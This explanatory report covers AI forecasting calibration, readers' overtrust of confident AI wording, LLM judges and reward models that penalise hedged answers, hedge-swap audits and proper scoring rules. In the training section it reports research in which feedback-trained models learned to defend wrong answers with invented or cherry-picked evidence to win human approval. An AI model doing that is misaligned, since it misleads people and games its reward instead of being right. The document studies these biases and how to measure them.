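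In a survey of 41 bots in its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus found that bots that extremised their forecasts (moved them closer to 0% or 100%) tended to score lower (r = −0.30). The link wasn't statistically significant after allowing for the number of features tested, and makers of weaker bots may have been more likely to use the technique. Metaculus describes it as "contested" among bot makers.

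Corrections can still work. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that learned recalibration can do better than training a model specially for forecasting. Liptay and colleagues' specialised system, the best calibrated in their test, included a correction based on past calibration curves. But it also averaged several runs and checked the rationales for biases, so its results don't show how much the correction contributed. The direction and size of a correction should be based on the system's own resolved forecasts. Extremising Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts in September 2026, for example, would have made its 5% forecasts even worse.

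### The number, the reasoning and the model's internal state

Correcting the final probability doesn't change the rationale given with it, and the two may already have disagreed. Models use hedges inconsistently, and their stated confidence is only loosely related to the probabilities they assign internally to their answers. Sarfati and colleagues looked inside a model while it was forecasting.

Researchers recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and used them to train a small program called a *probe* to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about four percentage points for the probe and nine for the model's stated probability, but the two were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

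The probe had learned from resolved questions how often the model was right, while the stated probability had received no such correction. The probe's better calibration therefore doesn't mean that the model contained a better forecast than the one it stated. Since both discriminated equally well, recalibrating the stated probability might have worked about as well as using the probe. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with a model trained to be well calibrated, a recalibrated stated probability was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

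The probe was more useful for checking the written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the model's prompt and reran the forecast. They measured how far the stated probability moved, and how much the reasoning changed compared with ordinary variation between runs. Removing an article moved the probability by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader comparing the two explanations would have had no sign that the article mattered. Even in these cases, the probe's reading usually moved in the same direction as the forecast.

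The model's reasoning revealed the influence of false evidence much more often. When Sarfati and colleagues added an invented, misleading article, the forecast moved and the reasoning cited the article on 81% of questions. The forecast moved without any mention of the article on only 2.5%. These citations let a reader see where the error came from, but the forecast still relied on the false article.

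Much of the forecast was also formed before the model reasoned. Sarfati and colleagues compared normal runs of a larger model from the same developer with runs in which it had to answer immediately. The immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and the stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by only about two percentage points. However, this model received its articles in advance. Reasoning may matter more in a system that searches as it goes, because it also determines what the system reads next.

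### Stories and vivid news

A model's written reasoning often has little effect on its answer. Lu tested whether changing the style of that reasoning matters by giving models the same news with two kinds of prompt. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model it was a superforecaster and asked it to weigh the factors that could raise or lower the probability. In the story prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Lu specified that they were never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes wrote a scene in which they regretted a mistaken prediction.

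On the main set of questions, 11 of the 12 models had worse Brier scores with the story prompt. o3 was the best model with the direct prompt, scoring 0.135, but its score rose to 0.199 with the story prompt. On the smaller set, ten of the 12 models did worse with the story prompt, but o3's score rose only from 0.138 to 0.154, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The story didn't make every model more confident, and the two Claude models became strongly underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. This differs from the scenario exercise in which Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities for every outcome they imagined. Lu's experiment changed several things at once, including the date, the fictional setting and the claim that the speakers were infallible. It gives a good reason not to ask for forecasts as scripts, but it doesn't show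 that considering scenarios is harmful. In the Metaculus survey, bots that used scenario analysis scored about the same as the others.

News can mislead a model in more specific ways. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten extracts from articles. They describe three kinds of error:

- *Recency bias.* Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model first said no. After reading about "record highs", it said yes and was wrong.
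- *Giving too much weight to rumours.* A model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China wouldn't exceed 150% by the end of June. Headlines calling a rise "likely" changed its answer to yes, though no such tariff was in force by the deadline.
- *Definition drift.* Asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model correctly took it to be an academic programme. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it answered about that instead.

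News also helped on some subjects. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% without news to 68% with it, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven questions.

The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. It reports that GPT-4.1 got 88% of geopolitical questions right with a Brier score of 0.40. If the model had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, its score couldn't have been worse than 0.34, even with probabilities of 50% on every right answer and 100% on every wrong one. The scoring may have treated confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes". The examples of changed answers don't depend on the Brier scores, but the study can't establish whether news made the models overconfident.

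A forecast can also change when no news has been added. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a small-model forecasting system twice on the same material. The probability moved by six points on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 50%. A test of how added news affects forecasts needs to subtract this variation between runs, as Sarfati and colleagues did when they tested the effect of removing articles.

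Confident wording in a source can also influence a forecast. Liptay and colleagues asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a national strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 72% in one run and 75% in another, relying mainly on the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total" and that there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, the president had said the union would meet later to decide when to strike. The specialised system gave 30%, citing progress in the negotiations. The two sides reached an agreement in December, and no such strike took place.

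This mistake resembles the confidence heuristic, with the model as the listener. The example comes from 130 questions that Liptay and colleagues picked because the model had done badly on them, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake. Human forecasters who reviewed those questions found serious errors of judgment in 24. One of the main kinds was misjudging whether leaders would do what they said.

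### Does the comparison with human experts hold?

Tetlock's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes is the hardest finding to apply to AI. It describes how a person tends to think across many questions. A model's reasoning can rely on one big idea in one answer and draw on several in the next, simply because of how the model was prompted. Its style is therefore weaker evidence of how it forecasts than a person's would be, especially if the probability was largely settled before the model wrote its reasoning.

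The evidence on good forecasting habits is also weaker for models. Among people, more accurate forecasters used more comparison classes. In the Metaculus survey, bots that explicitly estimated base rates scored no better than the others (r = 0.02), and neither did bots that criticised their own forecasts. Liptay and colleagues found that 38% of their specialised system's rationales had reasons the forecast might be wrong as a main theme, compared with at most 10% for the commercial models. But they had designed the structure of their system's rationales, so the template may explain part of the difference.

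How much an AI system revises its forecasts also depends on how developers set it up. Among human experts, foxes revised their views more than hedgehogs did after a surprise. Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast the same questions every two days as new evidence arrived. When it could see its earlier forecast and notes, its changes were about three quarters the size of the market's. Without them, its changes were about a quarter larger than the market's and went in the same direction only half the time. The notes improved accuracy slightly overall, but they could preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September, all four models had lowered their forecasts of an increase because their notes focused on weaker inflation.

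Fame is another poor basis for comparing models with experts. Experts in demand were more overconfident than their colleagues, perhaps because confidence attracted attention. A model can't have become overconfident by defending its own public reputation, because it has none, although the company selling it has a reputation and customers. But Tetlock's experts were overconfident even when their forecasts were anonymous, so the lack of an audience doesn't prevent overconfidence. Training can also make a model overconfident, for example when raters prefer answers that sound certain.

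A model can answer the same question thousands of times, which no expert can do without remembering the last answer. Researchers can therefore measure how unstable its forecasts are and average out some of the variation. But agreement between runs can be misleading. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 questions that another model had found difficult. All eight runs were on the same side of 50% for 125 questions, and that was the wrong side for 89 of them. Agreement would be a better sign of accuracy on ordinary questions, but repeating a forecast can't remove an error that every run shares.

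Tetlock's finding about averages therefore still applies. Averaging helped hedgehogs because their big ideas differed, and it may help models only if they differ too. The average forecast of Liptay and colleagues' four commercial models had a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single model. In Tao and colleagues' test, however, the average of four models was no better than the best one. Those models had all read the same search results, which may have given them the same blind spots.

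The findings about feedback also apply to AI models. Weather forecasters are well calibrated partly because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results. A model can answer 1,400 questions in far less time than Tetlock's experts needed for about 97 each, so researchers can quickly collect a useful record. But the model doesn't learn from that record unless developers use it to retrain the model or correct its forecasts. The conjunction rule applies to models as much as to people.

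A past record is less dependable for an AI system than for a person, because the system's model or prompts can change. Most superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. When Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro without changing the prompt or research, the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129. Metaculus let bot makers change their models and prompts during its spring contest, so a bot's season score could combine the results of several different systems.

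Even the same model version can become less well calibrated when the setup around it changes. In another of Liptay and colleagues' tests, the models read prepared research summaries and couldn't search for themselves. Grok's calibration gap grew from about 5 points to 14, GPT-5.4's from 10 to 16 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7 to 12, while Gemini's stayed at about 11. Grok fell from best calibrated to third. A calibration record is therefore a guide to future forecasts only if it identifies the model version, the prompt, the source of evidence and any correction applied afterwards, and the system still uses the same ones.

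## Do human raters and automated judges reward certainty in AI answers?

People tend to trust an AI system's answers more than they should, and a hedge lowers their trust whether or not the answer is right. Many automated judges also mark down hedged answers, even when given the correct answer. But almost all of this evidence comes from factual questions. When people rated real forecasting rationales, they rewarded length and overlooked extreme confidence.

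### What readers learn from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much people can tell from a model's prose. They showed 301 people a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probability for each answer, which the readers couldn't see.

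In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the exam questions, these readers also greatly overestimated how often the model was right.

In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Steyvers and colleagues spread these versions evenly across the questions, so the wording gave no clue to whether an answer was right. Readers still trusted "sure" answers most and "not sure" answers least. They also trusted longer explanations more, though these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

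The researchers then simulated a model whose hedges matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which a reader had happened to see "not sure" with a low internal probability, "sure" with a high one, and so on. In these responses, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. Such hedges can help readers see when to check another source, but their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they rarely knew more than the model. Across the exam experiments, when readers overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

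Other experiments asked people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people hard geography questions and only the opening words of the model's answer, so they had to judge mostly by the wording. People relied too much on assured wording in all five languages tested. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to express its confidence on exam questions, about 15% of its most assured answers were wrong.

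Customers of human advisers also often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, but a model can gain trust without sounding emphatic. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on plain answers with no expression of confidence than on assured ones. Models rarely express confidence unless asked, so their ordinary style already gets the most trust.

Adding signs of uncertainty doesn't always make readers more careful. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy as well as their trust. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more and didn't help them find its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied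 on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of checking the answer themselves.

### How a hedge changes an automated verdict

Developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the output of people or other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test of such judges called EMBER. Its main experiment has four steps:

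1. The researchers take a question, a reference answer and an AI system's answer that people have already marked right or wrong.
2. GPT-4o writes one version of the answer with an assured phrase, such as "I am confident", and another with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure". The facts stay the same, and people check the results.
3. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and one version, and says whether that version is correct.
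4. The researchers compare its verdicts on the plain, assured and hedged versions.

The table shows how many of 844 correct answers by GPT-4 each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Assured | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

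(The paper's main table has GPT-4 Turbo accepting slightly more hedged answers than plain ones, but it appears to have swapped that judge's results for right and wrong answers. The figures above combine the paper's separate results for its two sets of questions.)

The smallest judge did worst, but stronger models weren't always less affected by hedging. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 percentage points when answers were hedged, while Llama-3-70B's fell by only three. Hedging also raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3-8B rejected from 47% to 87%, so it mostly made the model more likely to reject answers, whether right or wrong. The model's overall accuracy fell from 87% to 54%.

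None of these judges accepted assured answers more often than plain ones, so they penalised doubt more than they rewarded certainty. The same was true when they chose between a right answer and a wrong one without a reference answer. When both answers were plain, Llama-3-8B chose the right one 77% of the time. When the right answer was hedged, this fell to 52% if the wrong one was assured and 47% if the wrong one was plain.

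Such a bias can reverse a ranking of AI systems. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model's answers beat a weaker one's in 59% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, they won only 23% of the time.

Human graders did not show this bias. Three people marked 100 plain answers, three marked the assured versions and three marked the hedged versions, all with reference answers. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively. This doesn't contradict Steyvers and colleagues' results, because the readers in that study had no reference answers and had to rely on other clues.

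Some of the judges' caution may also be reasonable, because the hedges in EMBER included "I don't know" and "seems unlikely", which can change what an answer means. But the human graders saw hedges from the same list and still marked the answers accurately.

### Are newer judges less easily swayed?

EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on more recent judges in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then had a model rewrite the preferred answer to sound less sure and the other to sound more assertive. They kept the 351 pairs in which another model judged the preferred answer to be still better. They then counted how often a judge that had originally chosen the preferred answer switched to the other one.

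| Judge | Switched to the worse answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Four models trained specially as judges | 26% to 68% |

An assertive tone changed the better general models' verdicts much less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Its effect on them was probably even smaller than these figures suggest, because an inconsistent judge switches some verdicts regardless of tone. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Length was a bigger problem than assertiveness for several judges. For example, o4-mini switched in 30.5% of cases when the worse answer was made longer.

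*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that stronger judges were less biased, but still showed some bias. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of a very small model's verdicts and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model. This result concerns the effect of answer order, not hedging. The newest judges that Zhou and colleagues tested came out in 2025, so it remains uncertain how much the leading judges of late 2026 penalize hedging.

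### How a preference for certainty can enter training

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences in three stages. First, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developers then train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and finally train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose confident answers slightly more often, the reward model can learn to score answers partly on tone, and the last stage can exaggerate that preference. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" may also encourage confident answers.

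Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models right and wrong answers to factual and mathematical questions, either plain or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

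Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the models. They compared each model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, found the direction in which the activations differed, and removed it before the model calculated its score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

Such a correction can be too strong. In a related experiment, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence when they could identify the right answer. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the full correction, but fell to almost zero with a correction 1.5 times as strong. For the model that started with the highest correlation, the full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13.

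Correcting one bias can also create another. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them from favouring long answers, penalised correct long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when one bias is corrected, training can shift to another feature that wins approval. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports only modest improvements from retraining reward models on pairs of answers designed to counter several stylistic biases, including biases towards jargon and vagueness.

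Evidence about the final stage concerns persuasion in general, not just certainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or cherry-picked. People approved of the answers more, but the answers were hardly any more correct.

This is compatible with Alur and colleagues' view that training on people's ratings makes AI forecasts too cautious. A model could learn to keep its probabilities close to 50% and still explain them in unhedged prose.

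### Do these findings apply to forecasts?

EMBER and the experiments by Steyvers, Rathi, Fein and their colleagues all used questions with known answers. A correct answer is still correct when hedged, so a judge that rejects it has made a mistake. A forecast can't be checked until its question resolves, and "I'm not sure" may fairly describe a 55% chance. The experiments therefore don't show that people or LLM judges prefer AI forecasts with confident wording.

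The best evidence about forecasts comes from rationales that people wrote. In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters rated the usefulness of one another's rationales from 1 to 5 without seeing the accompanying probabilities. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of 5,190 rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts.

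| Feature | Correlation with human rating | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | – | .07 |
| Length (square root of word count) | .62 | −.03 |

The raters were experienced forecasters with guidelines for good reasoning, but they rewarded length, which was almost unrelated to accuracy. They also agreed only weakly with one another.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past data, oversimplifying or showing extreme confidence. A statistical model trained on earlier years combined these scores into a measure that correlated with accuracy at .23. When the analysis controlled for length and the other patterns, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast. The raters gave it almost no weight, so they neither rewarded certainty in these rationales nor treated it as a warning.

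The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the raters, because only GPT-4o saw the probabilities. It could therefore check whether a rationale supported the forecast, which was one of the most useful patterns. In a second set of 42,809 rationales, both methods were weak at predicting the accuracy of a single forecast, though people's helpfulness ratings did slightly better than the pattern scores (.19 against .16). The pattern scores were better at identifying accurate forecasters across at least ten rationales (.46 against .33).

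In a smaller study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.4 predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A prompt written with experts' help produced more comprehensive reasoning but no more accurate predictions. LLM judges graded the reasoning consistently but agreed only weakly with trained human annotators, so a judge's consistency doesn't guarantee that its grades are sound.

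### Keeping tone out of the grade

The simplest precaution is to score a forecast's probability before reading its rationale. Once a question has resolved, reviewers can calculate the Brier score without reading the rationale at all. For an open question, they can write down their own probability first, then read the rationale and note how much it changed their estimate and which fact was responsible. These studies did not test this procedure with forecasts. The closest evidence comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which found that LLM judges were more consistent when they wrote down their criteria before comparing answers.

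Reviewers can also have a model *rewrite all the rationales in one neutral style*, at about the same length. The evidence for this is indirect too, because Zhou and colleagues used rewriting to create a bias, not to remove one. The rewrites also need checking. Zhou and colleagues discarded 149 of the 500 pairs in their assertiveness test because, after rewriting, the checking model did not agree with the original human preference, though it might have disagreed with some of those preferences before the rewriting too. A good rewrite would delete "undoubtedly" but keep "new wage figures come out before the meeting", which is a reason for doubt.

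Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of LLM judges, lists a tendency to favour recognisable names over anonymous ones. But a model's style may still identify it. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores were weakly related to how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Removing the name and rewriting the text would hide the author better than either step alone.

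The evidence is stronger for *grading specific points instead of an overall impression*. A reviewer might ask whether the rationale gives a base rate, whether that rate is right and whether the probability follows from it. Karvetski and colleagues' pattern scores are a version of this. Two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present. The scores were much better at identifying the worst rationales than at separating good from excellent ones, so they are more useful for screening out bad rationales than for choosing the best. Like other signs of careful reasoning, the patterns may become less useful if developers reward AI systems for displaying them.

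Telling a judge to ignore tone is less dependable. In EMBER, warning Llama-3-70B that expressions of confidence "may be deceiving" reduced its penalty for hedging from 16.5 to 14.2 points when it chose between a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one. But when it marked single answers right or wrong, the warning increased its penalty for hedging in right answers from 3.0 to 4.3 points. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the penalty to 7.7 points in the first task and increased it to 13.6 in the second.

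As with averaging forecasts, adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that panels usually improved verdicts, while debates between judges often made them worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives a formula for how much a panel improves accuracy. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 82% of the time when the correlation between their verdicts is 0.5.

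### A hedge-swap audit

Organisers can test a judge on their own material by changing only the hedges. Suppose a forecasting contest uses an LLM judge to decide whether rationales are good enough to publish. The organisers pick 200 rationales with a wide range of probabilities and prepare two versions of each. One plain version says that the central bank has cut its rate at about half its meetings in similar conditions and that two of nine members voted for a cut last time, then ends:

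"This supports a forecast of 65%."

The hedged version gives the same facts and ends:

"I'm not entirely sure, but this seems to support a forecast of 65%."

A person checks that the facts and probabilities are the same in each pair. The judge then grades every plain version twice and every hedged version once, without access to its earlier verdicts. The second plain grading shows how often its verdict changes even though the text is the same. The invented results below compare the second plain grading and the hedged grading with the first plain grading, in which 120 of the 200 rationales passed.

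| Later grading | Changed from pass to fail | Changed from fail to pass | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version again | 9 | 7 | 118 |
| Hedged version | 30 | 8 | 98 |

If hedges made no difference, about as many verdicts should change in one direction as in the other. Zhou and colleagues check this with McNemar's test, which uses only the verdicts that changed:

Hedged version: (|30 − 8| − 1)² / (30 + 8) = 11.6

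Plain version again: (|9 − 7| − 1)² / (9 + 7) = 0.06

A value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 audits, so the judge almost certainly penalises hedges. The penalty is 22 passes, or 11% of the rationales. Counting only the 30 lost passes would exaggerate it, because nine rationales lost their pass when the judge graded the plain versions a second time, with no change of wording.

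The organisers should repeat the test with assured wording and analyse forecasts near 50% separately from those near 0% or 100%. A judge might reasonably penalise "this clearly settles the matter" beside a forecast of 55%, but that doesn't justify scoring "this clearly supports 55%" above "this supports 55%". If they change the judge or its prompt, they should rerun the audit on new rationales with different hedges, since the new prompt may make the judge ignore only the phrase "I'm not entirely sure".

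## Which scoring rules make false certainty costly?

An LLM judge may mark a forecast down for hedged wording, while a Brier score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. But some other numerical scores that look just as fair reward forecasters for exaggerating their certainty.

### Four ways to score a 70% chance

Suppose the central bank really has a 70% chance of cutting its interest rate. Call that chance q, and call the probability that the forecaster reports p. The squared error will be (1 − p)² if the bank cuts and p² if it doesn't, so on average:

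Expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms gives a more useful form:

Expected loss = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) term comes from the unpredictability of the event, and the forecaster can't change it by reporting a different number. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for reporting anything other than q. When q is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while reporting 95% gives 0.21 + 0.25² = 0.2725.

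Nobody knows the true chance, but the algebra is the same if q stands for what the forecaster believes, so forecasters expect to score best by reporting their actual belief. This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, at least for forecasters who want the best average score. A prize for coming first can change the incentive. A forecaster who sincerely but mistakenly believes in a 95% chance will still report 95%, and making that mistake over many questions will worsen their average score.

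The table shows the average score for different reported probabilities under four scoring rules when the true chance is 70%. Lower is better for the first three. The log score here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error | Calls on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | – |
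| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 | 70% |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier and log scores by reporting 70%. Under absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, the best report is 100%. Raising the report by one point reduces the error by a point when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and adds a point when it doesn't. Absolute error therefore rewards forecasters for claiming certainty about any event they think is more likely than not.

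When forecasts are scored by squared error, each further step towards certainty reduces the penalty by less if the forecast is right and increases it by more if it is wrong. Moving from 70% to 71% reduces the penalty by about 0.006 if the event happens and increases it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.006 equals 0.3 × 0.014, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gains nothing on average by moving in either direction.

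In the earlier example of two stock advisers, the one who always said 90% does better on absolute error than the one who always said 75% (0.30 versus 0.375, where lower is better), but worse on the Brier score.

If forecasters are scored by how many calls they get right, a report of 51% gets the same score as a report of 100%, so they have no reason either to exaggerate or to avoid exaggerating. Statisticians would still call this score proper, because an honest report never has a lower expected score than a dishonest one, but not *strictly* proper, because many dishonest reports do equally well. If clients prefer confident advisers, advisers scored this way will adjust their reports to suit them.

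Even a strictly proper score penalizes small exaggerations very little. Under the Brier score, saying 75% when the chance is 70% adds an average penalty of 0.0025, while saying 95% adds 25 times as much. The score therefore strongly deters false certainty but does little to discourage mild overstatement.

### Brier score or log score?

Since both scores reward honest forecasts, the choice between them depends on which errors matter most. They differ most on rare events. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and an engineer puts it at 0.01%. On average, the error adds 0.0001 to the engineer's Brier score and 0.036 to their log score. Saying 60% when the chance is 70% adds 0.01 to the Brier score and 0.022 to the log score. The engineer's error therefore gets a Brier penalty about 100 times smaller than the 60% forecast does, but a larger log penalty.

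An insurer who relied on the engineer would charge a hundredth of the right premium, so they would want the log score. Someone deciding which of two election stories to prepare would make the same choice whether the forecast was 1% or 0.01%, so they would lose nothing by using the Brier score.

The log score also penalises a single confident error much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score, which later forecasts can't offset. Organisers can prevent this by limiting how extreme a forecast may be. With a limit of 0.1%, the worst possible log score on a question is about 6.9. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so one question out of 20 can't move the average by more than 0.05.

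In an invented example, Cara and Dan forecast the same 20 events, all of which happen. Cara does better on 19 of them because she gives them higher probabilities than Dan does, but she gives the last one only a 1% chance.

| | First 19 events | Last event | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 80% each | 1% | 0.087 | 0.442 |
| Dan | 70% each | 30% | 0.110 | 0.399 |

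Cara does better on the Brier score and Dan on the log score. The case for the log score is that adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the questions are unrelated, the totals show how much probability each forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. Dan gave it 2.4 times as much as Cara did. A claim of 99% certainty should fail once in 100 attempts, and this one failed in a set of 20.

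The Brier score has a case because 19 questions should perhaps count for more than one. Cara may have misread a deadline or typed 1% instead of 10%, or the administrator may have resolved the question unexpectedly. Cara would have won on both scores with a forecast of 10% on the last event. In tests of AI forecasting systems, software sometimes extracts the wrong number from a model's answer, which is a good reason to report the Brier score as well.

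However, the Brier score isn't always the better choice for small samples. Suppose 20 unrelated events each have a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 95%. The second forecaster will get the better Brier score about 11% of the time but the better log score only about 4% of the time, because it takes four misses to lose on the Brier score and only three on the log score.

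Neither score can penalize a forecaster for understating the chance of rare events if none of them has happened yet. Among 100 unrelated events with a 1% chance each, there is a 37% chance that none will occur. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.01% for each will do better on both scores than one who said 1%.

Luck can account for a lead in real contests, even with many questions. Metaculus scores forecasts with a version of the log score (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, *Introducing FORECAST*, 2025). In its summer 2026 contest, the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In earlier seasons, leads of 11.3, 17.7 and 20.03 points were statistically significant, but a lead of 8.9 was not.

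For a general record of several hundred questions, the Brier score is easier to interpret than the log score and less easily distorted by an accident. The log score is better when much depends on small probabilities. If the two scores rank forecasters differently, it is often because of a handful of questions, which someone can then read.

### What exaggeration does to each part of the score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy devised a way to split the Brier score into uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination. This split shows whether a poor score comes from lack of knowledge or from false certainty. The table applies it to four invented forecasters who answer the same 100 questions. Forty of the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.24 for all four, and each forecaster's Brier score is 0.24 plus miscalibration minus discrimination.

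| Forecaster | What they say | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Informed | 70% for 50 events, of which 35 happen; 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| Exaggerating | 95% and 1% for the same two groups | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| Random | 70% and 10%, assigned by lot; 20 events happen in each group | 0.090 | 0 | 0.330 |

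The exaggerating forecaster knows as much as the informed one and sorts the events into the same groups. The entire penalty for their false certainty counts as miscalibration, so someone with the record could remove it by reading each 95% as 70% and each 1% as 10%. Relabelling could not help the base-rate forecaster, who needs more information about the individual events. The random forecaster's probabilities vary as much as the informed one's, which may look like expertise, but they score worse than saying 50% every time.

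The split is exact only if the forecasts in each group are identical. Real forecasts take dozens of values, so researchers group similar ones, and the width of the groups affects the result. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that a crowd's miscalibration was 0.0043 with groups one percentage point wide and 0.0015 when the same forecasts were put in groups five points wide. Those figures correspond to typical gaps of about 6.6 and 3.9 points. The researchers also had to reweight the data, because some questions had up to 20 times as many forecasts as others and would have dominated the result.

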